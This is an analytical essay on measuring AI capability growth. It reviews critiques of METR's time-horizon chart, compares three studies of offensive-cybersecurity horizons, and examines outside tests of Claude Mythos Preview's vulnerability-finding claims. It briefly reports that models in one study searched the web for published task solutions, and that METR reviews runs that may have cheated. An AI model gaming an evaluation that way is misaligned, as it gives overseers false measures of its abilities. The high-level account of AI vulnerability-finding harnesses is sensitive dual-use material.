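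This changes how to interpret part of the chart more than it changes the overall direction. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that a similar flat or steep stretch could appear among tasks longer than METR's current ones, so a doubling from 20 to 40 hours may not mean the same thing as earlier doublings.

A different definition of time horizon can also produce much faster growth. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines a model's horizon as the longest task on which it is more reliable than METR's human testers. By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. Comparing models with people is reasonable, since people fail long tasks too, but METR says its testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. Those failures would understate people's reliability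 and make the models look better by comparison.

### Were the 80% horizons ten times too long?

Moss claimed that METR overstated 80% horizons by roughly a factor of ten. "80% success" can mean an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty for its length, which Moss called typical, or an 80% success rate across all tasks of that length, which Moss called marginal. The marginal horizon is shorter because the hardest tasks lower the average more than the easiest ones raise it. Moss believed METR had calculated something close to the typical horizon, when users need the marginal one. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had reported about 15 minutes, while Moss's marginal figure was 0.8 minutes.

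METR staff disputed this in the comments, arguing that the curve uses all attempts at tasks of a given length, easy and hard, so it already estimates something close to the marginal rate. Moss conceded that calling METR's figure typical had been wrong, but still doubted that the figure was marginal, because the calculation never explicitly averages over differences in difficulty.

METR has the better argument. If a model always passes half of the one-hour tasks and always fails the other half, plotting its results against task length gives a 50% success rate at one hour, with no need to model each task's difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian also define the time horizon from the average success rate at each length.

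METR's later checks also contradict a tenfold error. For Opus 4.6, its figures imply an 80% horizon of about 67 minutes under a local regression, which assumes no particular shape, compared with 71 minutes from the formula. If the 71-minute estimate were ten times too long, the local regression should have given about 7 minutes.

A statistician who works with METR had built another Bayesian model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that Moss's lower figures came partly from tasks whose human times were only estimates. Errors in those estimates look like real differences in difficulty, which shortens the marginal horizon. Moss agreed that this could explain the gap. The exchange was public, used shared data, and corrected an error in the critique within the comment thread.

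### The human times

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticised the human baselines, which are harder to check. METR recruited its testers mainly through its employees' professional networks. It had 286 successful attempts for the 97 tasks in its main group, or about three per task. It also paid testers $50 to $100 an hour, so they earned more if they took longer.

Bonuses partly offset the incentive to work slowly that comes with hourly pay. METR paid a bonus for success and a larger one to the fastest person on each task. Each task had about three successful attempts, so roughly one in three of those would have earned the speed bonus. That gave testers some reason to hurry, although Witkin considered the speed bonus too unlikely to matter. Nobody can tell from the recorded times how fast the same people would have worked for a fixed fee.

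Witkin had better evidence that the times were too long for experts. On problems from METR's own code, METR's engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than the outside testers. METR had also watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent 25% to 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

METR accepts that its times are probably longer than those of an expert who knows the project. It recommends reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or a freelance contractor two hours. The comparison with METR's engineers therefore partly measures familiarity with the code, and doesn't show that the testers were slow for newcomers. But a reader who takes "human time" to mean an experienced employee's time will overestimate what the AI can replace.

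Supporters of the chart replied that if all the times are too long by the same factor, the doubling time doesn't change. Witkin answered that the errors probably aren't uniform, because expertise may save more time on long tasks than on short ones. Suppose the recorded times are right for one-minute tasks but five times too long for eight-hour tasks, with the error growing steadily in between on a logarithmic scale. A doubling time of 4.3 months then becomes about 5.8 months. If the recorded times for eight-hour tasks are 18 times too long, it becomes about 8 months. Growth would still be exponential in both cases.

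In a January 2026 response to critics, one of the original study's main authors wrote for METR that even errors related to task length should have little effect on the doubling time, because task lengths span a roughly 10,000-fold range. The author was less confident about recent acceleration, since most of the longer tasks have no measured human times. According to the statistician who replied to Moss, only about 5 of the 30 longest have them.

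*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the uncertainty in human times in the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. METR leaves those attempts out, which makes tasks look shorter, so not every flaw in the baselines exaggerates AI's abilities.

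The baselines are too weak to support a precise horizon for any one model, but only large errors that increase with task length would change the growth rate much. Witkin therefore goes too far in concluding that nothing could save the chart. One reader suggested that Witkin and METR write down their predictions of how much faster testers would be if they were paid differently, and then test them, which would settle more than another analysis of the existing times.

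Another reply to Witkin was that similar trends appear in other kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared these, though its data for many of the benchmarks was less robust. In comments at Transformer, Witkin objected that those benchmarks share the same problems, including that human completion times are guessed and that AI companies train heavily on them. If so, the benchmarks' agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they didn't share these problems.

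### METR's own correction and checks

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected its statistical code, which had mistakenly applied regularisation, a penalty on steep slopes. The penalty made every curve slightly too flat. For strong models, which pass most of METR's tasks, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so their 50% horizons came out too long. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, had less effect on those of older models, and generally raised 80% horizons.

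METR does not say in its research note or update log who found the mistake. The error remained for almost a year after the first study appeared, despite the attention the chart received.

METR then looked for other choices that could change its results. Occasional failures on very easy tasks had a surprisingly large effect. The fitting method heavily penalises a curve that predicts 99.9% success on a task the model fails, so a few such failures can flatten the whole curve. METR altered the Opus 4.6 data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours.

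The table shows the effect of several other choices on the same model. The figures for one shared slope and for the Weibull curve are approximate because they come from METR's noise-adjusted results and the percentage changes beside them.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected standard analysis | 11 h 59 min |
| Weibull curve, borrowed from survival statistics | about 11 h 10 min |
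| One slope shared by all AI models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Standard curve, adjusted for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Standard curve, private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in human times | 5 h 20 min |

About 15% of the tasks are public. Leaving them out changed most models' 50% horizons by only 5% to 10%, but cut Opus 4.6's by 40%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the tasks behind the drop. Nearly all of the difference came from a few tasks that involve optimising a program or model as far as possible, which Opus 4.6 is unusually good at. It succeeded every time on one task that Opus 4.5 had never solved. METR therefore attributes the drop to the small number of tasks. That is plausible, but the private-only figure is still a reasonable alternative estimate.

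The adjustment for errors in human times is more speculative. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. To estimate this effect, METR added more random error to the times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. METR can't rule out a true reduction anywhere from 0% to 60% for the strongest models.

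The lowest figure in the table, 5 hours 20 minutes, is almost exactly at the bottom of the 95% interval Cotra reported. METR's wide interval therefore covered these alternatives, but readers who quoted "12 hours" without the interval made the estimate seem more precise than it was. Most of the reasonable changes METR tried lowered the figure, which suggests that 12 hours was more likely too high than too low. However, counting failed human attempts would raise the figure.

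Outside analyses have had some influence on METR. Its staff told Moss that the 80% horizon had begun as an afterthought, and that outside interest was one reason for the new Bayesian work on it. METR also took the Weibull curve from Gus Hamilton, who had already fitted it to METR's data. It found that the curve predicted unseen results about as well as the standard one, but didn't adopt it for its published figures. METR didn't switch to one shared slope in the analysis its methods page describes either, although a shared slope predicted unseen results best in its own tests.

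### METR's latest results and the missing data

METR's methods page still describes a separate curve for each AI model. It also describes six attempts per task and human review of runs that may have cheated. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026 and warned the same day that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) is METR's next update and includes new robustness checks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs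 useful. Even so, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

The new tasks address a weakness that no reanalysis of the old data could fix. Reanalysis can reveal a coding mistake, a badly fitting curve or an interval that is too narrow, but it can't show how a model would do on work that METR never included. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports METR-style horizons at 80% success that are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from another capability index, so part of the gap may come from that conversion. Even so, a gap that large is a good reason not to treat a horizon on METR's tasks as a forecast for everyday research work.

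Some other questions need only data that METR already holds. Moss had only one combined human time per task, and so had to treat uncertain lengths as exact. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger testers, and has asked METR for the data. If METR did, the recorded times for hard tasks are too short compared with those for easy ones, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows. Witkin suspects the opposite bias. An anonymous tester code and a time for each attempt would be enough to begin, and METR could release these without publishing its private tasks.

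## Applying an evaluator's method to new tasks

Cybersecurity is only one part of METR's task set, so measuring how fast AI is improving at hacking alone requires applying METR's method to new tasks, not just reanalysing its data. Between July 2025 and mid-2026, three studies estimated time horizons for offensive cybersecurity (finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems). The first was by one engineer working without funding, the second by a small non-profit that hired ten security professionals, and the third by AISI. Comparing them shows how closely the cheapest study's results match those of the other two.

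### Peters's solo study

Peters, an Australian software engineer, published *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* in July 2025 as a "rough research note" written mainly to learn. The study combined 552 tasks from five benchmarks. Two of them, NL2Bash and Peters's own CyBashBench, test the writing of short terminal commands. The tasks in the other three, InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF and CyBench, come from capture-the-flag contests, in which players attack a practice system to retrieve a hidden string. About two-thirds of the tasks were terminal commands that should take an expert four minutes or less.

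Each of nine models made one attempt per task. Peters allowed 15 tool calls on the easiest contest and 25 on the other two, then fitted METR's curve to each model's results and a trend line to the seven models that were state of the art when released. The best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of about 6 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every 5 months since 2019.

Only the 40 CyBench tasks had human completion times from real contests, based on how long the first successful team took. For most of the other tasks, Peters estimated a few completion times by hand, asked Claude Opus 4 to estimate more, reviewed its answers and repeated the process. Peters had no professional hacking experience and relied heavily on AI for the long, complex tasks.

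Peters listed this as the study's first weakness, followed by four more:

- The models had almost certainly seen many of the tasks in training.
- The prompts and tool limits could have raised or lowered scores.
- One attempt per task left a lot to chance.
- The AI model that graded the terminal commands could make mistakes.

Peters also caught models searching the web for published solutions, and had to restrict their network access.

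Surprisingly, the small model o4-mini narrowly beat the larger o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Peters thought this was probably noise. A commenter on Peters's LessWrong post replied that o4-mini also matches or beats o3 on most science and mathematics benchmarks, so the ranking may be real.

The trend also depends on models that are unevenly spread over time. Three date from November 2019 to March 2022 and four from June 2024 to June 2025, a gap that exists partly because companies had withdrawn older models. Peters assumed that the two oldest would fail every contest task and gave them zeros. An exponential curve still fits the seven horizons closely, accounting for 94% of the variation (R² = 0.94). With seven points, that R² implies a 95% interval of about 3.9 to 7.0 months for the doubling time. The interval reflects only the scatter around the curve, not errors in the human times.

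### Lyptus brings in professionals

The second study, Lyptus Research's *Offensive Cybersecurity Time Horizons* (2026), continued Peters's work. In late 2025, Peters announced an extension of the project with Jack Payne, who was leading it. Peters later reported on the charitable grants site Manifund (*3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*) that two grants had led to the formation of Lyptus, a non-profit research group in Australia. The grants also paid for the study.

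Peters and Payne planned to fix most of the weaknesses Peters had listed by using three to five attempts per task and having professionals estimate how long the tasks take humans. They also added two benchmarks built from flaws in real software, CVE-Bench and CyberGym, because all the longer tasks in the first study had come from contests. The finished study used 291 tasks from seven benchmarks, including all five that Peters had used, and ten offensive-security professionals calibrated the human times.

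Clark quotes the main results in *Import AI 452*. Horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, but every 5.7 months among models released since 2024. The newest closed models, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, had 50% horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours, above both trend lines.

Those two horizons apply to a budget of two million tokens per task. With ten million tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The larger figure is much less certain because it is extrapolated beyond the longest task, which takes a human 6.8 hours according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary of the study.

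The same summary reports that Lyptus reran only the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed. This gave the model a second chance as well as a larger budget. If attempts were independent, a second chance would raise a success rate of *p* to 1 − (1 − *p*)², which reaches 50% when *p* is about 29%. On curves with slopes of 0.9 and 0.6, the two values used earlier for METR's data, a model has a 29% success rate on tasks 2.7 and 4.3 times as long as its 50% horizon. A second attempt alone could therefore produce the 3.4-fold increase in the horizon that Lyptus found. It probably contributed much less, because Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data that repeated attempts at the same task usually end the same way. Rerunning every task at the larger budget would remove this uncertainty.

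### AISI's private tasks

AISI wrote its own tasks and keeps them private. In November 2025, it estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every 8 months, at both 50% and 80% success. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time at 80% success was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. If the November estimate also covered earlier models, part of the change comes from the choice of starting date.

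METR's software trend also depends heavily on which years are included. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives METR's doubling time as 196 days for 2019 to 2025 but 131 days since 2023.

When AISI left out one model at a time, the doubling time in its February result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This suggests that no single model was responsible for the result, but it doesn't test the human times or the choice of tasks. The strongest models' horizons all depend on the same six tasks of eight hours or more.

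The suite, whose longest task takes 12 hours, is now too easy to measure the limits of newer models. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six long tasks on every attempt within the token limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. Without failures on long tasks, AISI can't tell where either model's success rate begins to drop. It therefore can't say how far the two models are above the 4.7-month trend, or whether they mark the start of a faster one.

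Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate horizons. The limit keeps the models comparable, but it probably hides some of the growth. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular tested models with much larger budgets and found that those released in November 2025 made better use of the extra tokens than older ones. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

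### Which numbers can be compared

| | Peters (July 2025) | Lyptus (2026) | AISI (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 552, from five public benchmarks | 291, from seven benchmarks | Private suite |
| Human times | Mostly estimated with AI help | Calibrated by ten professionals | Over a third timed, the rest estimated by experts |
| Limit per task | 15 or 25 tool calls in contests | 2 million tokens | 2.5 million tokens |
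| Success rate | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Doubling time since 2019 | About 5 months | 9.8 months | – |
| Recent doubling time | – | 5.7 months, since 2024 | 4.7 months, since late 2024 |
| Example of a horizon | 6 minutes, best models of mid-2025 | 3.2 hours, Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 minutes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The two recent doubling times are roughly comparable even though they use different success rates. If the slope of the success curve stays the same from model to model, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so both double at the same rate. AISI's November estimate was 8 months at either success rate, which is consistent with this.

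Peters's line starts with GPT-2 in 2019. From that starting point, Peters's doubling time is 5 months and Lyptus's is 9.8 months, well outside the interval of 3.9 to 7.0 months. Lyptus's 5.7-month figure is closer to Peters's but covers a different period. Over the 67 months between the releases of GPT-2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, horizons would grow about 11,000-fold with Peters's doubling time and about 110-fold with Lyptus's 9.8 months.

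### Was the trend right?

Most of the disagreement concerns the oldest models. Extending Peters's trend back from 6 minutes gives GPT-2 a horizon of about 0.03 seconds, far shorter than any task in the study. According to The Decoder, the Lyptus study put GPT-2's horizon at 30 seconds. This higher starting point makes Lyptus's trend line less steep, even though Lyptus also found much longer horizons for recent models.

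The professionals' times help explain this. The unsigned summary gives Lyptus's range of human times for each benchmark, which readers can compare with Peters's.

| Benchmark | Human times in Peters's study | Human times in Lyptus's study |
|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench | 1 to 30 seconds | 5 seconds to 5.6 minutes |
| NL2Bash | 4 seconds to 4 minutes | 9.5 seconds to 18 minutes |
| InterCode-CTF | 10 seconds to 10 minutes | 4.5 to 41 minutes |
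| NYU CTF | 2 minutes to 6 hours | 35 minutes to 6.8 hours |
| CyBench | 2 minutes to 25 hours | 37 minutes to 6.3 hours |

Lyptus used fewer tasks, so some of these ranges may differ because it dropped the shortest or longest ones. Still, Lyptus's times are several times longer than Peters's for short tasks, but not for the longest ones. Peters's times span a factor of 90,000, or about 16.5 doublings, while Lyptus's span a factor of about 4,900, or 12.3 doublings.

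Compressing the scale slows the measured growth, because the same improvement in success then covers fewer doublings. If the compression were even, Peters's doubling time of 5 months would become about 6.7 months, still short of 9.8 months. The remaining difference could come from the different tasks, budgets and models, or from uneven changes at the short end of the scale, where GPT-2's horizon lies.

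So Peters's trend for 2019 to 2025 was probably too steep. It still forecast later progress well, as Lyptus and AISI went on to measure recent doubling times of 5.7 and 4.7 months. Some of that success was luck, because much of the trend's slope came from old models that Lyptus rated far higher.

### How far off was the level?

Peters's trend predicts a horizon of about 18 minutes for the best models of February 2026. Lyptus measured 3.2 hours, about ten times as long, for Opus 4.6, which was released that month. Peters's trend doubles every 5 months, so it would not have reached 3.2 hours until July 2027. A government that planned its defences using the solo study would have been about right on the pace of progress but would have expected this ability some 17 months too late.

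The two teams also tested some of the same models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Working back from Opus 4.6 at Lyptus's recent rate gives a horizon of just under an hour for a leading model released in April 2025, when o3 came out. Since Opus 4.6 is above Lyptus's trend line, the true figure for that date is probably somewhat lower, though it would still be several times Peters's 6 minutes.

AISI's result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 also suggests that the level of Peters's trend was too low. The trend gives a 50% horizon of about 10 minutes for September 2025, when Sonnet 4.5 came out. AISI put the model's 80% horizon at 16 minutes, so its 50% horizon must have been longer. This comparison assumes that AISI's tasks are similar to Peters's, but it doesn't depend on the slope of the curve.

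Lyptus and AISI, by contrast, roughly agree. AISI's 80% horizon of 16 minutes converts to a 50% horizon of about 75 minutes with a slope of 0.9, or about 160 minutes with a slope of 0.6. Extending Lyptus's trend back from Opus 4.6 gives about 115 minutes for the same month. This is only a rough check because the slopes come from METR's software data, but the two teams used similar token limits, and their estimates are far closer to each other than to Peters's.

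Peters's figure is probably low partly because it relies on first-solve times. These show how long the fastest team in an international contest took, not a typical professional, and Peters used them to anchor estimates for the other contests. When a LessWrong reader pointed this out, Peters agreed that it could explain much of the gap with METR's software horizons, which were about ten times longer.

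The limit of 25 tool calls probably also lowered the result. In its tests with AISI, Irregular let models take up to 1,000 turns, and success rates kept rising. Peters also notes in the later post that Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 82% of Anthropic's selection of CyBench tasks on the first attempt in November 2025, in Anthropic's own set-up. By Lyptus's times, every CyBench task takes a professional at least 37 minutes, but Peters's trend would give a model released in November 2025 a 50% horizon of 13 minutes.

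Refitting Peters's results with Lyptus's human times would show how much of the gap comes from the baselines. Both teams have published their data, so this would need no new model runs.

### Errors that the studies share

Three studies with similar results count as three pieces of evidence only if their errors are independent. If *n* equally precise estimates have errors with a correlation of *ρ* between each pair, averaging them is only as informative as averaging this many independent ones:

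*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Three estimates are worth 1.5 independent ones if their correlation is 0.5, and about 1.2 if it is 0.8. Nobody knows the true correlation between these studies, but overlap in their methods and staff gives some idea of where it is high.

Lyptus and Peters share a researcher, a method and five benchmarks, so Lyptus's study is better evidence of Peters's own mistakes than of any errors the two may share. For example, if models had memorised solutions to the public contests, both teams' horizons would be too long. Joel Becker of METR wrote on Manifund that he had asked Peters to submit the proposal and had fully funded it. These ties don't suggest that the numbers are biased, but a team with this background is less likely than a hostile critic to question METR's whole approach.

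AISI's study is more independent, since AISI wrote its own tasks and recruited its own experts. Its tasks are private, so published solutions can't explain its trend. Lyptus's recent trend is similar, so contamination is less likely to explain it.

All three teams still measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. Nguyen and Fithian found a range in METR's data where longer tasks were little or no harder for models. If hacking tasks have a similar range, a small improvement could raise a model's time horizon from a few minutes to half an hour in all three studies, so agreement between them would not reveal the problem.

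The tasks also all have clear goals, automatic scoring and targets with no defenders. A shared growth rate on them is therefore weak evidence about how fast AI is improving at attacks on well-defended organisations.

Comparisons between models are less sensitive to errors in human times, because every model faces the same tasks. Lyptus found that the open-weight model GLM-5 trailed the best closed models by 5.7 months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months for two later open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI matched success rates and progress through simulated attacks, without calculating horizons. Lyptus and AISI found similar lags using different measures and tasks, though for different models.

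Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) is a further check that does not use human times. It combined scores from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Most of the benchmarks test whether a model can exploit a known flaw. On this index, the version of Claude Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to partners in April 2026 was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

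Epoch AI's index supports AISI's finding that both models beat the earlier trend, but it isn't fully independent because it includes Lyptus's results on two benchmarks and AISI's results on several of AISI's own benchmarks. However, much of the jump for Mythos Preview came from tests that none of the three horizon studies used, including two new benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

Official statements can also repeat existing evidence. In December 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. AISI works with the NCSC, which turns findings about AI into advice for businesses. The NCSC's warning should count as additional evidence only if it drew on more than AISI's measurements.

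## Testing whether cheaper models can do the same

Outsiders ran many substitution tests after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and restricted it to selected partners. Most of these outsiders had no access to the model and so could not rerun Anthropic's tests, but they could download the software in which it had found flaws and give the same code to other models.

### What Anthropic claimed

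Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, wrote that the model, when directed by a user, could find previously unknown flaws "in every major operating system and every major web browser" and exploit them, meaning build working attacks that use them. Their main example was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a free operating system, which the model "fully autonomously identified and then exploited" to take complete control of a server. By "fully autonomously" they meant that no human took part after the initial request.

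Anthropic used a simple harness that gave the model the source code and a running copy of the software on an isolated machine, with a one-paragraph prompt asking for a security flaw. The model first ranked the files by how likely they were to contain a flaw. Separate copies then examined different files, starting with the most likely, and could run the software to test suspected flaws. A final copy assessed whether each reported flaw was real and important. The model scanned hundreds of FreeBSD files over several hours.

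The whole search cost far more than the one run that found the most serious flaw. Anthropic spent just under $20,000 on about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, another free operating system. The runs found that flaw, which was 27 years old, and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found it cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only "with full hindsight", because nobody knew in advance which run would succeed.

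Anthropic's clearest comparison with an older model measured how often each could turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. But after several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, Mythos Preview could not exploit any of the remotely triggerable flaws it had found.

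Anthropic also said that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, but outsiders could check very few of them. Over 99% of them were still unfixed, so Anthropic withheld the details.

The claim therefore covers choosing where to look, recognising a flaw, rejecting false alarms, building an exploit, and doing all of this without help. A cheaper model could match Mythos Preview on one of these abilities and fail on the rest.

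### Eight out of eight

AISLE, a start-up that sells AI tools for finding software flaws, published its test within days. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how the company gave eight cheap models the one FreeBSD function that contained the showcase flaw. The prompt explained what the function did and where its data came from. Each model answered once, without tools. All eight flagged the flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens.

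The models did much worse on the OpenBSD flaw, even though the prompt hinted at the kind of behaviour to consider. Only gpt-oss-120b explained the whole flaw. Kimi K2 explained part of it, and Qwen3 32B, which had rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, called the OpenBSD code robust. This suggests that the models scored perfectly on FreeBSD partly because that flaw was easy.

AISLE also tested more than 25 models on a short program that looks unsafe but isn't. Several small models got it right, while many larger ones did not. Fort concluded that security ability is "jagged", with no model best at everything. That may be true, but AISLE used only one example of each skill and ran many models just once, so some of the changes in ranking could be due to chance.

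Fort called the results an upper bound on what these models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan, because AISLE had given them the right function and often a hint. Some headlines, such as The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, claimed more than the test showed.

### The repaired code

Chase Brower, an outsider, gave gpt-oss-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort accepted this as a fair test. AISLE then ran six models three times on each version. The models were correct in all 18 runs on the flawed code, but in only 6 of 18 on the repaired code.

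Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a test flags, here 18 out of 18, or 100%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves alone, here 6 out of 18, or 33%. The models therefore raised a false alarm in the other 67% of runs on repaired code. Together, these figures give the likelihood ratio of the verdict "flawed":

likelihood ratio = sensitivity / (1 − specificity) = 1.0 / 0.67 = 1.5

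The models were only 1.5 times as likely to label code "flawed" when it was flawed as when it was sound, so the label was weak evidence of a flaw. To update the odds of a flaw, we multiply them by this likelihood ratio of 1.5. If flawed and sound code are equally likely at the start, a "flawed" label raises the odds from 1:1 to 1.5:1, or the probability from 50% to 60%.

Flaws are much rarer than that in a real search. If one function in 1,000 has a serious flaw, a tool with these error rates would flag that function along with about 666 sound ones. AISLE's original test could not reveal this problem, because a program that always answered "flawed" would also have scored eight out of eight.

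The pooled ratio also hides large differences between the models.

| Model | Correct on flawed code | Correct on repaired code | Likelihood ratio of "flawed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Undefined (no false alarms) |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 (each) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 |

The verdicts from the three models in the bottom row carried no information. The result for gpt-oss-120b is promising, but it rests on only three runs, and a model that guessed at random on the repaired code would get all three right one time in eight.

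The false-alarm rate would probably be lower on ordinary code. The repaired function is almost identical to the flawed one, so it is harder to identify as sound than most sound code. Fort also thinks the prompt nudged the models towards reporting a flaw, though that would have raised their detection rate too.

### Giving the models less help

Other testers gave the models more code and fewer hints. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) compared whole files with single functions. In Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, the testers chose the right file, and each model divided it into pieces and examined each one. Fort's *System Over Model* tested an automated pipeline on a whole file, and clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* reran it on about 50 files. Niels Provos, who had added the flawed code to OpenBSD in 1998, built a harness in which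 one agent directs several specialised ones. His *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model* (2026), republished by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, describes the harness.

| Test | Code the model saw | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, single function | The function with the flaw | 8 per flaw for each of five models | Three leading closed models identified the FreeBSD flaw in 24 of 24 runs; results on OpenBSD varied |
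| Semgrep, whole file | The file with the flaw | 8 per flaw for each of five models | The right function was the main finding in 3 of 80 runs |
| Vidoc Security | The right file, in pieces chosen by the model | 3 per flaw for each of two models | FreeBSD 6 of 6, OpenBSD 3 of 6 |
| AISLE's pipeline | One FreeBSD file of 1,653 lines | 3 per version for each of six models | Correct in 13 of 18 runs on flawed code and 17 of 18 on repaired code |
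| clearbluejar | About 50 FreeBSD files, 20,000 lines | 1 for each of two models | Both missed the flaw, but mostly caught it when steps were repeated |
| Provos | The OpenBSD component with the flaw | 1 described | Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the flaw but did not demonstrate it |

Semgrep's headline result, that no model was fully correct on a whole file, depends partly on strict marking. Full marks for the FreeBSD flaw required stating its exact extent, and no model did so even when given only the right function. The drop from 24 out of 24 to 3 out of 80 is better evidence that the amount of code matters, although the 80 runs also include the harder flaw and two weaker models.

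Both Semgrep and Vidoc tested Opus 4.6, which allows a more direct comparison. It missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs but found it in all three of Vidoc's, where it first divided the same code into pieces itself. Vidoc's agents could also look at other files, so the division may not explain the whole difference. Still, Opus 4.6 could narrow the search within a file without a person pointing it to the function. GPT-5.4 missed the flaw in all three runs with Vidoc's method.

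Vidoc also tested flaws in three other programs. Both models found one of them in every run but only partly identified the other two. Vidoc doesn't report false alarms, which makes the successes hard to evaluate. The FreeBSD file, for example, had 42 pieces, and a user would need to know what the agents reported about the other 41.

AISLE did measure one kind of false alarm with its pipeline. A cheap model summarises each file, looks for flaws, and sceptically reviews its own findings over several rounds. The pooled results give a likelihood ratio of (13/18) / (1/18) = 13, compared with 1.5 in the single-function test. But the two tests used different sets of six models. For the three models in both, the ratio rose from 2.25 to 6.

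Even the smaller improvement is uncertain, because it is based on nine runs per version and a single false alarm. A second false alarm would have halved either ratio. By Fort's description, a run on the repaired code succeeded if it reported nothing related to the showcase flaw, so false alarms about the rest of the file apparently didn't count. The pipeline did much worse on 15 other flaws that AISLE had previously found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. It reliably detected only a handful of them.

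### Searching more than one file

The clearbluejar test came closer to a real search because it covered a whole section of FreeBSD. Both open-weight models missed the flaw at first. Gemma 4 31B dismissed it while scanning, and gpt-oss-20b reported it but then rejected it on review. These misses were partly bad luck, because when clearbluejar repeated those steps, Gemma found the flaw in all 17 further scans of the file and gpt-oss-20b kept it in 11 of 14 further reviews. But clearbluejar repeated the steps separately, so the test doesn't measure how often the full process succeeds on all 50 files.

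Running a model again can catch a flaw it missed, but it can also raise more false alarms. If runs were independent and had the error rates of AISLE's pipeline, three runs would catch the flaw at least once 98% of the time, up from 72% for one run. The chance of at least one false alarm would rise from about 6% to 16%, so the likelihood ratio would fall from 13 to about 6.

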